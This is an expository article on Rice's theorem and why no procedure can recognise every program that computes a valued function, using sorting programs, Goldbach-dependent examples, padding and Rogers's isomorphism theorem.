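# Rice's theorem and the undecidability of valuing programs by the function they compute

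## What does it mean to value a program by the function it computes?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. If some of the functions that programs compute have a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program's function has that property. The theorem also bears on how an agent that cares about which computations take place could recognise the ones it cares about.

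The question comes from computationalism, the view that thinking consists in carrying out computations. In *Invention, Intension and the Limits of Computation*, Greif (2020) says that for the full-blown computationalist, computation in a certain narrow sense plainly is cognition, though he is partly sceptical himself. If the view holds for feeling as well as thought, whether a certain pain occurs depends on whether a certain computation runs. Anyone who wants less pain in the world must then want certain computations not to run, whether in a brain, in a data centre or on a machine nobody is watching. On this computationalist view of value, the value of a world depends on which computations happen in it.

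An agent that values a program by the function it computes cares about more than its own sensations. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, says in Filan's podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that we expect agents in the real world to care about things they do not necessarily observe directly. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, gives an agent beliefs about computations alongside its beliefs about physics. Before an agent can want a computation to happen or not to happen, it needs to know what would count as that computation happening. Many different programs can do the same job, so the agent has to specify which of them count as the one it values.

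### Programs, functions and decidable questions

A program here is a finite text written in a fixed general-purpose programming language and run on a machine with unlimited memory. The choice of language does not affect the theory, because every general-purpose language can express exactly the computations that a Turing machine can perform. Alan Turing described this idealised machine in 1936. It has a finite set of symbols, a finite set of states, a rule for passing from one state to the next, and unlimited memory.

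A mathematical function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. The function a program computes pairs each input with the output the program returns for it, and is undefined on inputs where the program runs forever. Two programs compute the same function when, on every input, either both halt with the same output or neither halts. All programs that never halt on any input therefore compute the same function, which is undefined everywhere. A program that halts on every input is called total.

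A yes-or-no question about programs or numbers is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer. "Is this number prime?" is decidable by trial division. A question is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. "Does this program halt on this input?" is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and answer yes when it stops. It is also the standard example of a semi-decidable question that is not decidable, since no procedure can always tell a slow program from one that will never stop. Kosoy told Filan that for this reason an agent necessarily does not know which programs ever produce an output.

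Decidability is a property of whole families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. An unsolved yes-or-no question is therefore not undecidable in this sense.

A valuation is a rule that assigns a number to each program. Write $\varphi_p$ for the function that program $p$ computes. A valuation $V$ is extensional if it depends only on that function:

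$$\varphi_p = \varphi_q \;\Rightarrow\; V(p) = V(q).$$

To value a program by the function it computes is to have an extensional valuation. In the simplest example, an agent values one function $f$, so $V(p) = 1$ if $\varphi_p = f$ and $V(p) = 0$ otherwise. An agent that wants to avoid $f$ can use $-1$ in place of $1$. An agent may also care about many functions to different degrees, but the difficulty already arises in the simple case.

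### Five sorting programs

Suppose an agent values sorting, the function that takes a finite list of whole numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. Sorting is only a stand-in for whatever computation an agent does care about. It is a useful example because each list has exactly one correct output, so there is no dispute over what the function is. Five programs will serve as test cases.

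- A is merge sort. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two sorted halves.
- B is insertion sort. It takes the entries one at a time and puts each into its place among those it has already sorted.
- C is A with its variables renamed and one idle line added, say a line that sets an otherwise unused variable to zero.
- D first checks, for each even number from 4 up to the length of the list, whether that number is the sum of two primes. If one fails, D returns the list unsorted. Otherwise it sorts the list as A does.
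- E goes through all the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. Only after finding one does it sort the list.

A and B compute the same function in very different ways. On a list of 1,000 entries, merge sort always makes fewer than 9,000 comparisons, while insertion sort can make as many as 499,500. C computes the same function as A in almost exactly the same way.

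D and E depend on Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. D sorts if and only if the conjecture is true. If it is true, every check succeeds and D sorts any list it is given. If it is false, let $m$ be the smallest counterexample and give D the list $m, m-1, \dots, 2, 1$. This list has $m$ entries, so D's checks run as far as $m$, the check on $m$ fails, and D returns the list in the wrong order. D is total in either case, because it makes only finitely many checks on any list and each check is finite.

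E does the opposite. If the conjecture is true, E searches forever on every input, so it computes the function that is undefined everywhere. If the conjecture is false, E finds the smallest failure after finitely many steps and then sorts, so it computes the sorting function. Exactly one of D and E is therefore a sorting program. Someone who wants sorting programs to run can know this without knowing which of the two to start.

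How hard it is to find out depends on the state of number theory. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, lists Goldbach's conjecture as open, and the popular-science blog Explaining Science (2019), in a post marked as updated in November 2026, still calls it unproven. That could change quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about the primes that had been open since 1859, was settled on November 20th, 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people had solved with artificial intelligence since September. If someone settles Goldbach's conjecture, D and E will no longer work as examples, but another open problem of the same form can replace the conjecture. The examples illustrate that judging a single short program can be as hard as finding a proof that mathematicians have sought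 for centuries, but proving that the general question is undecidable takes Rice's theorem.

Testing would not help much either. According to Explaining Science, computers have confirmed the conjecture for every even number below four million trillion ($4 \times 10^{18}$), so D correctly sorts every list shorter than that. A list of that length would fill 32 exabytes at eight bytes an entry, so no practical test will catch D returning a wrong answer. But an extensional valuation depends on the whole function, including its values on lists that nobody will write down, and D may or may not agree with A on those lists.

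### Text, algorithm and function

The difference between what a program computes and how it does so resembles an older distinction in the philosophy of language. In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's denotation, the thing it refers to, from its sense, which contains the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both denote the planet Venus but have different senses, so a person can believe that the morning star is shining and doubt that the evening star is. Frege held that a whole sentence likewise denotes its truth value, true or false, and that its sense is the way it presents that truth value.

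Frege did not define sense, and the logician Moschovakis proposed a mathematical definition in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*. He defines the sense of a sentence as the algorithm that computes its truth value, and its denotation as that value. For example, take the sentence "every $x$ stands in relation $R$ to some $y$, or some $z$ has property $Q$", about a finite collection of things. Its sense is the procedure that looks for a suitable $y$ for each $x$, separately looks for a suitable $z$, and returns "true" if either search succeeds. Moschovakis also allows ideal algorithms that search infinite collections, which no machine could finish doing, so his algorithms include some that no program can carry out.

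He gives three sentences of arithmetic as examples: that 1 + 0 = 1, that there are infinitely many primes, and that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). The first two are true, so they have the same denotation, but they mean different things. The third is an open problem, and we understand it without knowing its truth value. In the same way, a competent programmer can read D, follow every step and predict what it will do on any short list, and still not know which function it computes.

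Moschovakis also insists that an algorithm is not a program. A program is text, and the algorithm is what the text defines once someone has interpreted it. Two programs can therefore be the same at three levels. A criterion is textual (some writers say syntactic) if it depends on the program's exact text, intensional if it depends on how the program computes the function, and extensional if it depends only on the function. Greif draws the same distinction between extensional and intensional. He counts two methods as extensionally equivalent if they produce the same result, as the definitions of computability that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church gave in the 1930s turned out to do.

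| Pair | Same text? | Same method? | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | no | yes |
| A and C | no | yes, if the idle line does not count | yes |
| A and D | no | no | exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true |
| A and E | no | no | exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false |

The middle column is the least settled, since it depends on what counts as a method. On Moschovakis's definition, "P and Q" has the same sense as "Q and P", but "not not P" has a more complex sense than "P" because the double negation adds steps. By analogy, C's idle line might make it a different algorithm from A, though hardly in a way that a person would care about. Philosophers also use "intension" in different ways. In the tradition of Rudolf Carnap, the intension of a sentence is the function that gives its truth value in each possible world. Moschovakis objects that this definition cannot distinguish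 "1 + 0 = 1" from "there are infinitely many primes", since both presumably hold in every possible world. It would not distinguish A from B either, since they return the same outputs in every possible world. "Intensional" therefore has the finer meaning here, in which the method of computing the output matters.

Programs that never halt can compute the same function by different methods. Moschovakis compares two sentences about themselves: the liar, which amounts to "this sentence is not the case", and the truthteller, "this sentence is the case". Read as an algorithm, the liar is the instruction to carry out this same instruction and reverse the result, while the truthteller returns the result unchanged. Neither ever returns anything, so neither sentence has a truth value, but the instructions differ and so do the senses. Similarly, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, E computes the same function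 as a one-line program that loops forever. Every extensional valuation must then give the two programs the same number, although E tests sums of primes and the other program only loops.

### The dilemma

Each of the two obvious criteria has an advantage that the other seems to lack. The extensional criterion fits the idea behind computationalism that the same computation can happen in very different machines, which Greif places at the heart of Turing's conception. The textual criterion is easy to apply, since one can compare two texts character by character.

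1. An agent that values a computation needs a criterion that divides programs into some that count as the valued computation and some that do not.
2. The agent can use a criterion only if there is a procedure that, given any program whatever, halts with the right verdict on whether the program meets it.
3. Every criterion is either extensional or textual.
4. For an extensional criterion that some programs meet and others do not, there is no such procedure. This is Rice's theorem.
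5. A textual criterion gives different verdicts on some pairs of programs that differ only by a trivial rewrite, as A and C do.
6. A criterion that does this is not an acceptable account of what the agent values.

Therefore no criterion is both usable and acceptable, and an agent that values computations cannot have what it needs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. The premise about extensional criteria is a theorem, and the one about textual criteria is nearly true by definition. The claim that trivial rewrites should not matter is a value judgement, and a plausible one, because an agent that valued A and was indifferent to C would care about the programmer's variable names, which a compiler usually discards before the program runs.

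A criterion based on the algorithm is neither extensional nor textual, so the claim that every criterion is one or the other is false. To repair the dilemma, one would have to argue that each criterion between the two extremes is either undecidable or sensitive to rewrites that should not matter. That is a much stronger claim, and one would have to check it for each criterion.

The demand for a correct verdict on every program is equally open to challenge. Textbook proofs establish that A and B sort, and a programmer can easily see that C does too, so verdicts on many particular programs are possible without a general procedure. An agent might deal only with programs that have a built-in time limit, need verdicts only on the few programs it could actually run, or accept a probability when it cannot get a yes or a no. But D and E are short programs that a first-year student could write. Exactly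 one of them sorts, and an agent choosing between them today would have to do so without a proof.

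## What does Rice's theorem prove?

The dilemma depends on the claim that no procedure can apply an extensional criterion to every program. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. He treated a program as a way of listing a set of whole numbers, made up of all the outputs it ever returns. A class of such sets is trivial if it contains every set that a program can list or none of them. Rice showed that, for any other class, no procedure can determine for every program whether the set it lists belongs to the class.

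Lecture notes today usually state the result for functions, which is the form that applies to an agent that values a program by the function it computes. A set $C$ of programs is extensional if, whenever two programs $p$ and $q$ compute the same function ($\varphi_p = \varphi_q$), either both belong to $C$ or neither does.

> **Rice's theorem.** If $C$ is an extensional set that contains some but not all programs, then no procedure decides membership in $C$.

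The conditions are easy to meet. "Computes the sorting function", "halts on the empty list" and "never returns a list in the wrong order" all define such sets. The theorem covers any procedure that always halts with an answer, even one that runs the program for a while, searches for proofs about it, or compares its text with a library of known examples. Every such procedure gives a wrong answer on some program.

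### Run M, then sort

The usual proof shows that anyone who could recognise sorting programs could also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. To see why it is undecidable, suppose a procedure $H$ could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then one could write a program that takes a text $p$ and runs $H$ to check whether $p$ halts when its input is its own text. The program loops forever if $H$ outputs yes and halts if $H$ outputs no. Given its own text, this program halts exactly if it does not halt, so $H$ cannot exist.

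Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces Rice's theorem with the function that adds 1 to a number. The argument works the same way for sorting. Take any program $M$ and any input $x$, and write a new program $S_{M,x}$ that does the following with a list:

1. Set the list aside and run $M$ on $x$.
2. If $M$ halts, throw away its output and sort the list as program A does.

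If $M$ halts on $x$, then $S_{M,x}$ sorts every list, perhaps after a long delay. If $M$ never halts on $x$, then $S_{M,x}$ never reaches step 2 and computes the function that is undefined everywhere. So $S_{M,x}$ is a sorting program if and only if $M$ halts on $x$. We can write its text mechanically by pasting $M$, $x$ and A into a template. If a procedure could recognise sorting programs, we could apply it to the text of $S_{M,x}$ to decide whether $M$ halts on $x$. We don't have to run $S_{M,x}$ to do this, so it doesn't matter that $M$ might run forever.

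Program E has this form, with the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture as $M$. The proof uses the fact that any other program can take its place.

The general proof uses a program $N$ that never halts on any input. If $N$ is outside $C$, we pick any program $p$ in $C$ and write a new program, "run $M$ on $x$, then do what $p$ does", which is in $C$ exactly if $M$ halts on $x$. If $N$ is in $C$, we pick a $p$ outside $C$ instead, and the new program is outside $C$ exactly if $M$ halts on $x$. The property "never returns a list in the wrong order" needs this second version, because $N$ never returns anything and so has the property. Here $p$ can be the program that returns its input unchanged.

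*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a proof that does not depend on whether $N$ is in $C$. It takes a program $p$ in $C$ and a program $q$ outside it, and builds two new programs, "run $M$ on $x$, then do what $p$ does" and "run $M$ on $x$, then do what $q$ does". If $M$ halts on $x$, a recogniser for $C$ must accept the first and reject the second. If $M$ does not halt, the two programs compute the same function, so the recogniser must accept both or reject both. $M$ therefore halts on $x$ exactly when the recogniser accepts the first program and rejects the second.

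Brossard's own version replaces $M$ with a search for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure that decides whether such an equation has a solution, and no such procedure exists. Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the argument. Brossard presents the argument as free of self-reference, which is true of the new steps. But the standard proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable encodes halting computations as equations, so the self-reference remains in the result Brossard imports.

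### The program that contradicts its recogniser

Another proof uses no reduction to halting and gives, for each proposed recogniser, a program that it gets wrong. Suppose someone offers a procedure $R$ that always halts and answers yes or no to "is this a sorting program?". Consider a program $K$ that does the following with a list:

1. Obtain the text of $K$.
2. Run $R$ on that text.
3. If $R$ answers yes, return the list in reverse order. If $R$ answers no, sort the list.

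If $R$ outputs yes, $K$ turns the list 1, 2 into 2, 1, so $K$ is not a sorting program and $R$ is wrong. If $R$ outputs no, $K$ sorts every list, so $R$ is wrong again.

The suspicious step is the one in which $K$ obtains its own text. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, justifies it. For any program $x$ that takes two inputs, there is a program $u$ with

$$\varphi_u(z) = \varphi_x(u, z) \quad \text{for every input } z.$$

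One can write a program as though its own text were an extra input. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, calls a program's ability to access its own code "intensional recursion".

*Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (Caporaso and Corriero, 2007) carries out the construction in C. It starts with a small text-processing program that takes the text of a two-input program $y$ and returns the text of a one-input program, $\sigma(y)$. The new program contains $y$ in quotation marks and runs $y$ with that quoted text as the first input, so $\varphi_{\sigma(y)}(z) = \varphi_y(y, z)$. Computing $\sigma(y)$ takes only copying and pasting, without running either program.

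Now let $x_0$ be the program that, given $y$ and $z$, computes the text $\sigma(y)$ and then runs $x$ on $\sigma(y)$ and $z$. Set $u = \sigma(x_0)$. Then

$$\varphi_u(z) = \varphi_{x_0}(x_0, z) = \varphi_x(\sigma(x_0), z) = \varphi_x(u, z).$$

If $x$ returns its first input, $u$ is a program that prints its own text. To get $K$, let $x$ be the program that runs $R$ on its first input and then reverses or sorts its second input.

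To prove Rice's theorem in general, Caporaso and Corriero use a related result by Hartley Rogers that any procedure that turns program texts into program texts leaves the function of at least one program unchanged. If $C$ had a recogniser, a procedure could use it to turn every program in $C$ into a fixed program outside it, and every program outside $C$ into a fixed program inside it. This would change the function of every program, contradicting Rogers's theorem.

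The construction also applies to a recogniser that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever. It cannot answer yes about its own $K$, because $K$ would then reverse lists, or no, because $K$ would then sort them. So it runs forever, and so does $K$, which is therefore not a sorting program. Anyone who knows that the recogniser never errs can conclude this, even though the recogniser never answers no. Adding $K$ to the recogniser as a special case improves it, but the improved recogniser is a different program with a different $K$. Every recogniser of this kind can therefore be improved, and none is complete.

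### Numbers instead of verdicts

Rice's theorem also limits valuations that give each program a number instead of a yes or a no, which an agent might want in order to weigh computations against one another. Suppose $V$ is an extensional valuation, and some procedure always halts and prints $V(p)$ exactly, as a fraction. Then $V$ gives every program the same number. If it gave different numbers to $p$ and $q$, the programs with the same value as $p$ would form an extensional set that contains $p$ and not $q$, and we could decide membership in it by computing $V$ and comparing. Rice's theorem rules this out.

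An estimate might be enough for an agent. Suppose the value $V(p)$ of some program $p$ differs by $g > 0$ from $V(N)$, where $N$ is the program that never halts. Suppose also that a procedure $W$ halts on every program $r$ and returns a rational number satisfying $|W(r) - V(r)| \le e$, for some fixed $e < g/2$. If $V(p) > V(N)$ (the other case is the same with the signs reversed), then $V(N) + e < V(p) - e$, and some rational number $t$ lies between these two numbers.

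Let $r$ be the program "run $M$ on $x$, then do what $p$ does". If $M$ halts on $x$, $r$ has the value of $p$, so $W(r)$ is above $t$. If $M$ does not halt on $x$, $r$ has the value of $N$, so $W(r)$ is below $t$. Comparing $W(r)$ with $t$ would therefore decide the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no procedure can estimate the valuation with an error below $g/2$ on every program.

The recursion theorem gives a stronger result, whose proof does not single out the program that never halts. Let $p$ and $q$ be any two programs with $V(p) - V(q) = h > 0$, and suppose $W$ is never off by more than some fixed $e < h/2$. Choose a fraction $t$ between $V(q) + e$ and $V(p) - e$. Write a program that computes $W$ of its own text, does what $q$ does if the result is above $t$, and does what $p$ does otherwise. If its estimate is above $t$, its true value is $V(q)$, so the estimate is at most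 $V(q) + e$, which is below $t$. If its estimate is $t$ or less, its true value is $V(p)$, so the estimate is at least $V(p) - e$, which is above $t$. Both cases are contradictory, so no procedure has an error bound below $h/2$.

Suppose an agent gives sorting programs the value 1 and all other programs 0. A procedure that always answers ½, without looking at the program, is never off by more than ½, and no procedure can guarantee a smaller error. More generally, if the values are bounded, always guessing the midpoint of their range gives the smallest possible worst-case error. If the values are unbounded, for example because the agent values some functions at 10, others at 100, others at 1,000, and so on without end, no procedure can guarantee any limit on its error.

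These are statements about the worst case. A procedure might still give excellent estimates for nearly all the programs that an agent ever meets.

### How hard is the question?

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. Checking the even numbers one by one would eventually find any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so a search could at least show that D fails or that E succeeds, if either is the case. For the general question "does this program sort?", no search is guaranteed to confirm either a yes or a no.

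The arithmetical hierarchy ranks this kind of difficulty by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a condition that a procedure can check. "There is a step at which $M$ halts" and "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" are both on the first level. Questions of the form "for every $n$ there is an $m$ such that..." are on the second.

"Program $p$ sorts" is on the second level. It means that for every list there is a number of steps within which $p$ halts with the correct output. Given a list and a number of steps, one can check this by running $p$ for that many steps and comparing its output with A's. The same holds for any total computable function.

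The question is also complete for this form, which means that every other question of the same form translates into it. Take any condition $Q(n, m)$ that a procedure can check, and write a program that does the following with a list of length $n$:

1. For each $k$ from 0 to $n$, search through $m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ until $Q(k, m)$ holds.
2. When every search has succeeded, sort the list.

The program sorts every list exactly if, for every $k$, there is an $m$ such that $Q(k, m)$. If some $k$ has no such $m$, the program runs forever on every list of length $k$ or more.

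For example, let $Q(k, m)$ say that $m$ is greater than $k$ and that $m$ and $m + 2$ are both prime. The resulting program sorts every list correctly if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes. If there are, no finite number of successful tests will prove that the program always works. If there are only finitely many, the program hangs on long lists, and an observer cannot tell whether its search will ever end.

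Two other choices of $Q$ show that search must fail in both directions.

- Let $Q(k, m)$ say that $M$ halts on $x$ within $m$ steps. The program then sorts exactly if $M$ halts, so a procedure that could confirm every failure to sort could confirm that $M$ never halts.
- Let $Q(k, m)$ say that $M$ does not halt on $x$ within $k$ steps. The program then sorts exactly if $M$ never halts, so a procedure that could confirm every sorting program could also confirm that $M$ never halts.

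But no procedure can confirm every case in which a program doesn't halt. Running such a procedure alongside $M$ would decide the halting problem, since one of the two would always finish.

Even a magic box that answered every halting question would not be enough to decide whether $p$ sorts every list correctly. An agent with such a box could go through the lists one at a time, ask whether $p$ halts on each, and check the output if it does. If $p$ fails on some list, the agent will eventually find out. If $p$ sorts every list correctly, the checking never ends, and no other method using the box works for every program.

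Some functions are easier to test for than this. Whether a program computes the function that is undefined everywhere is a question on the first level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because a search can confirm any "no" answer by finding an input on which the program halts.

### What search can confirm

Some extensional properties are semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm every program that has the property. For example, we can confirm that a program returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2 by running it and waiting. Rice described a general procedure for confirming such properties of the sets of outputs that programs produce. It uses a list of finite sets, which he called key sets, and runs all programs in parallel, accepting a program as soon as its outputs include every member of some key set. He conjectured that every semi-decidable extensional property of these sets arises in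 this way. The conjecture was correct, and its version for functions is now named after him and Norman Shapiro.

> **Rice–Shapiro theorem.** Let $C$ be a semi-decidable extensional set of programs. A program $p$ belongs to $C$ if and only if some finite part of $\varphi_p$ is a function whose programs belong to $C$.

A finite part of a function is a table of finitely many of its input–output pairs, treated as a function that is undefined on all other inputs. The theorem shows that a confirmed yes for a program depends on only finitely many of its answers, and that its behavior on other inputs cannot undo that yes.

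Each half of the proof shows that breaking the rule would make it possible to confirm that an arbitrary $M$ never halts on $x$.

Suppose that $p$ belongs to $C$ but no finite part of $\varphi_p$ does. Put all inputs in a fixed order, and write a program that, on the $n$th input, runs $M$ on $x$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ halts in that time, the program loops forever. Otherwise it runs $p$ on its input. If $M$ never halts on $x$, this program computes $\varphi_p$ and belongs to $C$. If $M$ does halt, the program computes only a finite part of $\varphi_p$ and does not belong to $C$. A procedure that confirms membership in $C$ would then confirm that $M$ never halts on $x$.

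Suppose instead that the programs for some finite part of $\varphi_p$ belong to $C$, but $p$ does not. We can write a program that looks up its input in a table of that finite part and returns the entry if there is one. Otherwise, it runs $M$ on $x$ and, if $M$ halts, does what $p$ does. If $M$ never halts on $x$, this program computes the finite part and belongs to $C$. If $M$ halts, it computes $\varphi_p$ and does not belong to $C$. The same contradiction follows.

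This settles the simplest kind of valuation, in which an agent values a single function $f$. Suppose the set of programs that compute $f$ were semi-decidable. By the theorem, the set would contain the programs for some finite part of $f$. Since every program in the set computes $f$, that finite part would be $f$ itself. The set would then also contain every program whose function extends $f$. But a function with only finitely many defined values can always be extended to a different computable function, whose programs do not compute $f$. So no function has a procedure that confirms exactly the programs that compute it. Rice proved the corresponding result for sets.

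An agent that wants to prevent the computation of $f$ faces the same problem as one that wants to bring it about, because no alarm can go off for exactly the programs that compute $f$. An alarm could go off for every program that agrees with $f$ on a hundred chosen inputs. It would catch every program that computes $f$, but also many that differ from $f$ on other inputs.

A recent restatement concerns a program's text instead of its outputs. The preprint *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (Buono, 2026) argues that no initial segment of a program determines whether the program has a given non-trivial extensional property, because some continuations of the segment have the property and others lack it. This is plausible in a language that runs its text from top to bottom, because the first thousand characters do some finite amount of work, and the rest of the program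 can ignore the result and compute anything.

But this assumes that the opening steps finish. A program that begins with an endless loop computes the function that is undefined everywhere, whatever comes after the loop, so whether the statement is true depends on the language. The statement about initial segments is weaker than Rice's theorem because it rules out only recognisers that stop reading at a fixed point, though Buono presents the framework as stronger. For example, any initial segment can be continued into a text with an even or an odd number of characters, but you can still tell which by counting to the end.

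### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not apply to individual programs, so it does not conflict with the textbook proofs that A and B sort. Rice noted that there will "exist special methods for particular functions". A procedure that searches all proofs in a fixed formal system will confirm every program that the system can prove to be a sorting program. If the system proves only true statements, the procedure never wrongly confirms a program, but it will miss some sorting programs.

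The question is also decidable for any finite collection of programs, because a procedure can contain a table of the right answers, even if, as with D and E, nobody yet knows which table is right. The programs of up to a thousand characters form such a collection. A correct table exists for every length limit, but no procedure can take a limit and produce its table, since that procedure would decide the question for all programs.

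The theorem also assumes a general-purpose language, and in a weaker one the question may be decidable. Finite automata, for instance, read their input once from left to right, have a fixed number of states and no other memory, and answer yes or no at the end. If two automata with $m$ and $n$ states differ on any input, they differ on one shorter than $mn$ symbols, so one can decide whether they compute the same function by trying every input shorter than that.

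Rice's paper ends by showing that his result still holds if one considers only total programs, or even only primitive recursive ones, whose loops all have a limit fixed in advance. This extension applies to the set of outputs that a program lists and does not carry over to the function it computes. For example, whether a total program returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2 is a property of the function it computes, and one can decide it by running the program.

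Whether a total program sorts every list is still undecidable, as a variation on D shows. Instead of testing Goldbach's conjecture, the program runs $M$ on $x$ for as many steps as the list has entries. It returns the list unchanged if $M$ halts in that time and sorts it otherwise. This program always halts, and it sorts every list if and only if $M$ never halts on $x$. A later section discusses further questions about clocked programs, which have a built-in time limit.

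The theorem covers only extensional properties. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College contrast questions about the function a machine computes with structural questions about the machine, such as whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 tape cells on a given input. This question is decidable. A machine with $q$ states and three symbols that stays within 500 cells can be in at most $500 \cdot q \cdot 3^{500}$ configurations. If it runs for more steps than that without leaving those cells, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

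Other properties that are not extensional are still undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches its last line depends on how it is written, since two programs for the same function can differ on it, but deciding this in general would solve the halting problem. The theorem as Rice stated it also doesn't cover properties that combine the function with the running time, although some of them have similar theorems of their own. An agent that gives up the extensional criterion therefore still has to check whether its new criterion is decidable.

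## Can value attach to the program's text instead?

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from valuing exact texts, because the agent can always finish comparing a program with a list of the texts it values. But if the list contains only merge sort A, the agent gives no value to C, which is A with renamed variables and an added line that does nothing.

### Padding

Anyone can produce rewrites like C mechanically and without end.

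> **Padding lemma.** There is a procedure that takes any program $p$ and any number $n$ and returns a program $\mathrm{pad}(p, n)$ with $\varphi_{\mathrm{pad}(p,n)} = \varphi_p$. It never returns the same text for two different pairs $(p, n)$.

To prove it, *Lecture notes in Computability Theory* (Miller, 2008) adds one line at the end of $p$ that increases a variable by 1. The variable's name encodes both $p$ and $n$, so different pairs give different texts. The course notes for Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) pad register machines, which are idealised computers whose memory is a set of counters. The padded machine adds 1 to an unused counter $k$ times, resets it to zero, and then does what the original machine does.

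Programmers also produce such variants without meaning to. In *On the Semantics of Intensionality*, Kavvos (2016) points out that joining three programs end to end gives different texts depending on which two are joined first, though the function is the same.

How much a missed rewrite matters depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants sorting to happen loses little by refusing C, since it can run A, but it goes wrong when it has to recognise sorting already happening elsewhere. An agent that wants to prevent a computation is much worse off. If it blocks only the texts on its list, a padded copy of a blocked program still runs, and by the padding lemma anyone who wants to get round the list can make infinitely many such copies.

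The opposite error is to count a program as computing the valued function when it does not. Exact matching avoids this error if the listed texts are correct, but looser matching does not. Changing a single "less than" in A to "greater than" makes the program sort in descending order. The changed text differs from A's by one character, while C's may differ by dozens, so an agent that accepted every text close enough to A's could easily accept the broken program and reject C.

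### What every list gets wrong

A list of texts can be infinite and still easy for a procedure to check, as with "A, followed by any number of idle lines". A list is decidable if some procedure can always tell whether a text is on it. No decidable list comes close to matching the programs for a computable function $f$.

> **Theorem.** Every decidable list omits infinitely many programs for $f$, includes infinitely many other programs, or both.

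Any decidable list of the programs that compute $f$ is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a procedure could store the exceptions in a table, check the list for every other program, and so decide which programs compute $f$, which Rice's theorem rules out.

If the list contains only programs for $f$, all of its errors are omissions, so it omits infinitely many programs for $f$. If it omits none, it includes infinitely many programs that do not compute $f$. An agent that wants to block every program for $f$ must therefore also block infinitely many programs that compute something else.

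A search through the proofs of a sound formal system also misses infinitely many sorting programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those to the search and get a procedure that confirms every sorting program and no others, but no such procedure exists.

Given a decidable list of sorting programs, one can even write down a sorting program that is not on it. This is the self-reading program $K$ from the second proof of Rice's theorem, with a lookup in the list as its recogniser.

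### The same program in another language

A textual valuation also depends on the language. Caporaso and Corriero take a program that returns its input unchanged and write it in both C and Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. The C version copies one string variable into another, and the Bash version is the single line `echo $1`. An agent that values the C text gives no value to the Bash text.

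The agent could translate its list into any other language if each program had a counterpart there. The lecture notes *Recursion Theory* (2007) call a programming system acceptable if procedures can translate programs between it and a fixed standard system without changing the functions they compute. Ordinary general-purpose languages are all acceptable in this sense.

> **Rogers's isomorphism theorem.** Any two acceptable systems have a computable one-to-one correspondence between their programs that pairs each program with one that computes the same function.

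The proof in Miller's notes starts with a translator in each direction and uses padding so that neither ever returns the same text twice. It then builds the correspondence one pair at a time. To find a program's partner, it translates the program. If the result already has a partner, it translates that result back and then forward again, repeating until it reaches a program with no partner. This always happens, and every program along the way computes the same function. The proof alternates between the two languages so that every program in both gets a partner.

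An extensional valuation therefore carries over unchanged from one language to another, but a textual valuation does not, because the correspondence between programs is not unique. Suppose it pairs A with a merge sort in the other language and B with an insertion sort. Swapping the two partners gives another computable correspondence that preserves functions, but it pairs A with the insertion sort. The theorem does not determine which text in the new language is "the same program" as A.

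Some unusual programming systems, called Friedberg numberings, contain exactly one program for each computable function. Moelius (2012) discusses them in *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems*. Rice's theorem fails in these systems, because one can check whether a program sorts by comparing its text with that of the only sorting program. An agent could avoid the dilemma if it could translate every program it meets into such a system. But if a procedure $t$ did this for an ordinary language, then programs $p$ and $q$ would compute the same function exactly when $t(p) = t(q)$, and we could decide whether they do by comparing two texts. That question is undecidable, so no such translator exists.

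A running machine is also harder to judge because it has no single source text. Compilers for different chips turn A into different machine instructions. The machine may also be running an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out other programs. If the interpreter is carrying out A, the program on the chip is the interpreter, and A is part of its input. Dartmouth's notes compare this arrangement to an operating system, which decodes and runs programs that users install as binary files. A circuit built only for sorting may have no program text at all. The agent needs a rule for reading a text off a physical machine before it can use its list, and different rules can lead to different verdicts on the same machine.

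### Which rewrites are trivial?

The dilemma in the first section assumed that textual criteria assign different values to programs that differ only by a trivial rewrite. If every rewrite that preserves the function is trivial, then B is a trivial rewrite of A, and no general procedure can recognise trivial rewrites. The agent could instead choose a few kinds of edit that should not matter and undo them in every program before comparing texts.

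Suppose it renames the variables in order of appearance and standardises the layout. This undoes the renaming in C but leaves the idle line. A further rule could delete any line that only sets a variable to a fixed number, if that variable appears nowhere else. After both steps, C has the same text as A. Each step always finishes, so the criterion is still decidable, and the programmer's choice of names no longer affects the verdict. The dilemma's claim is therefore false for at least these edits.

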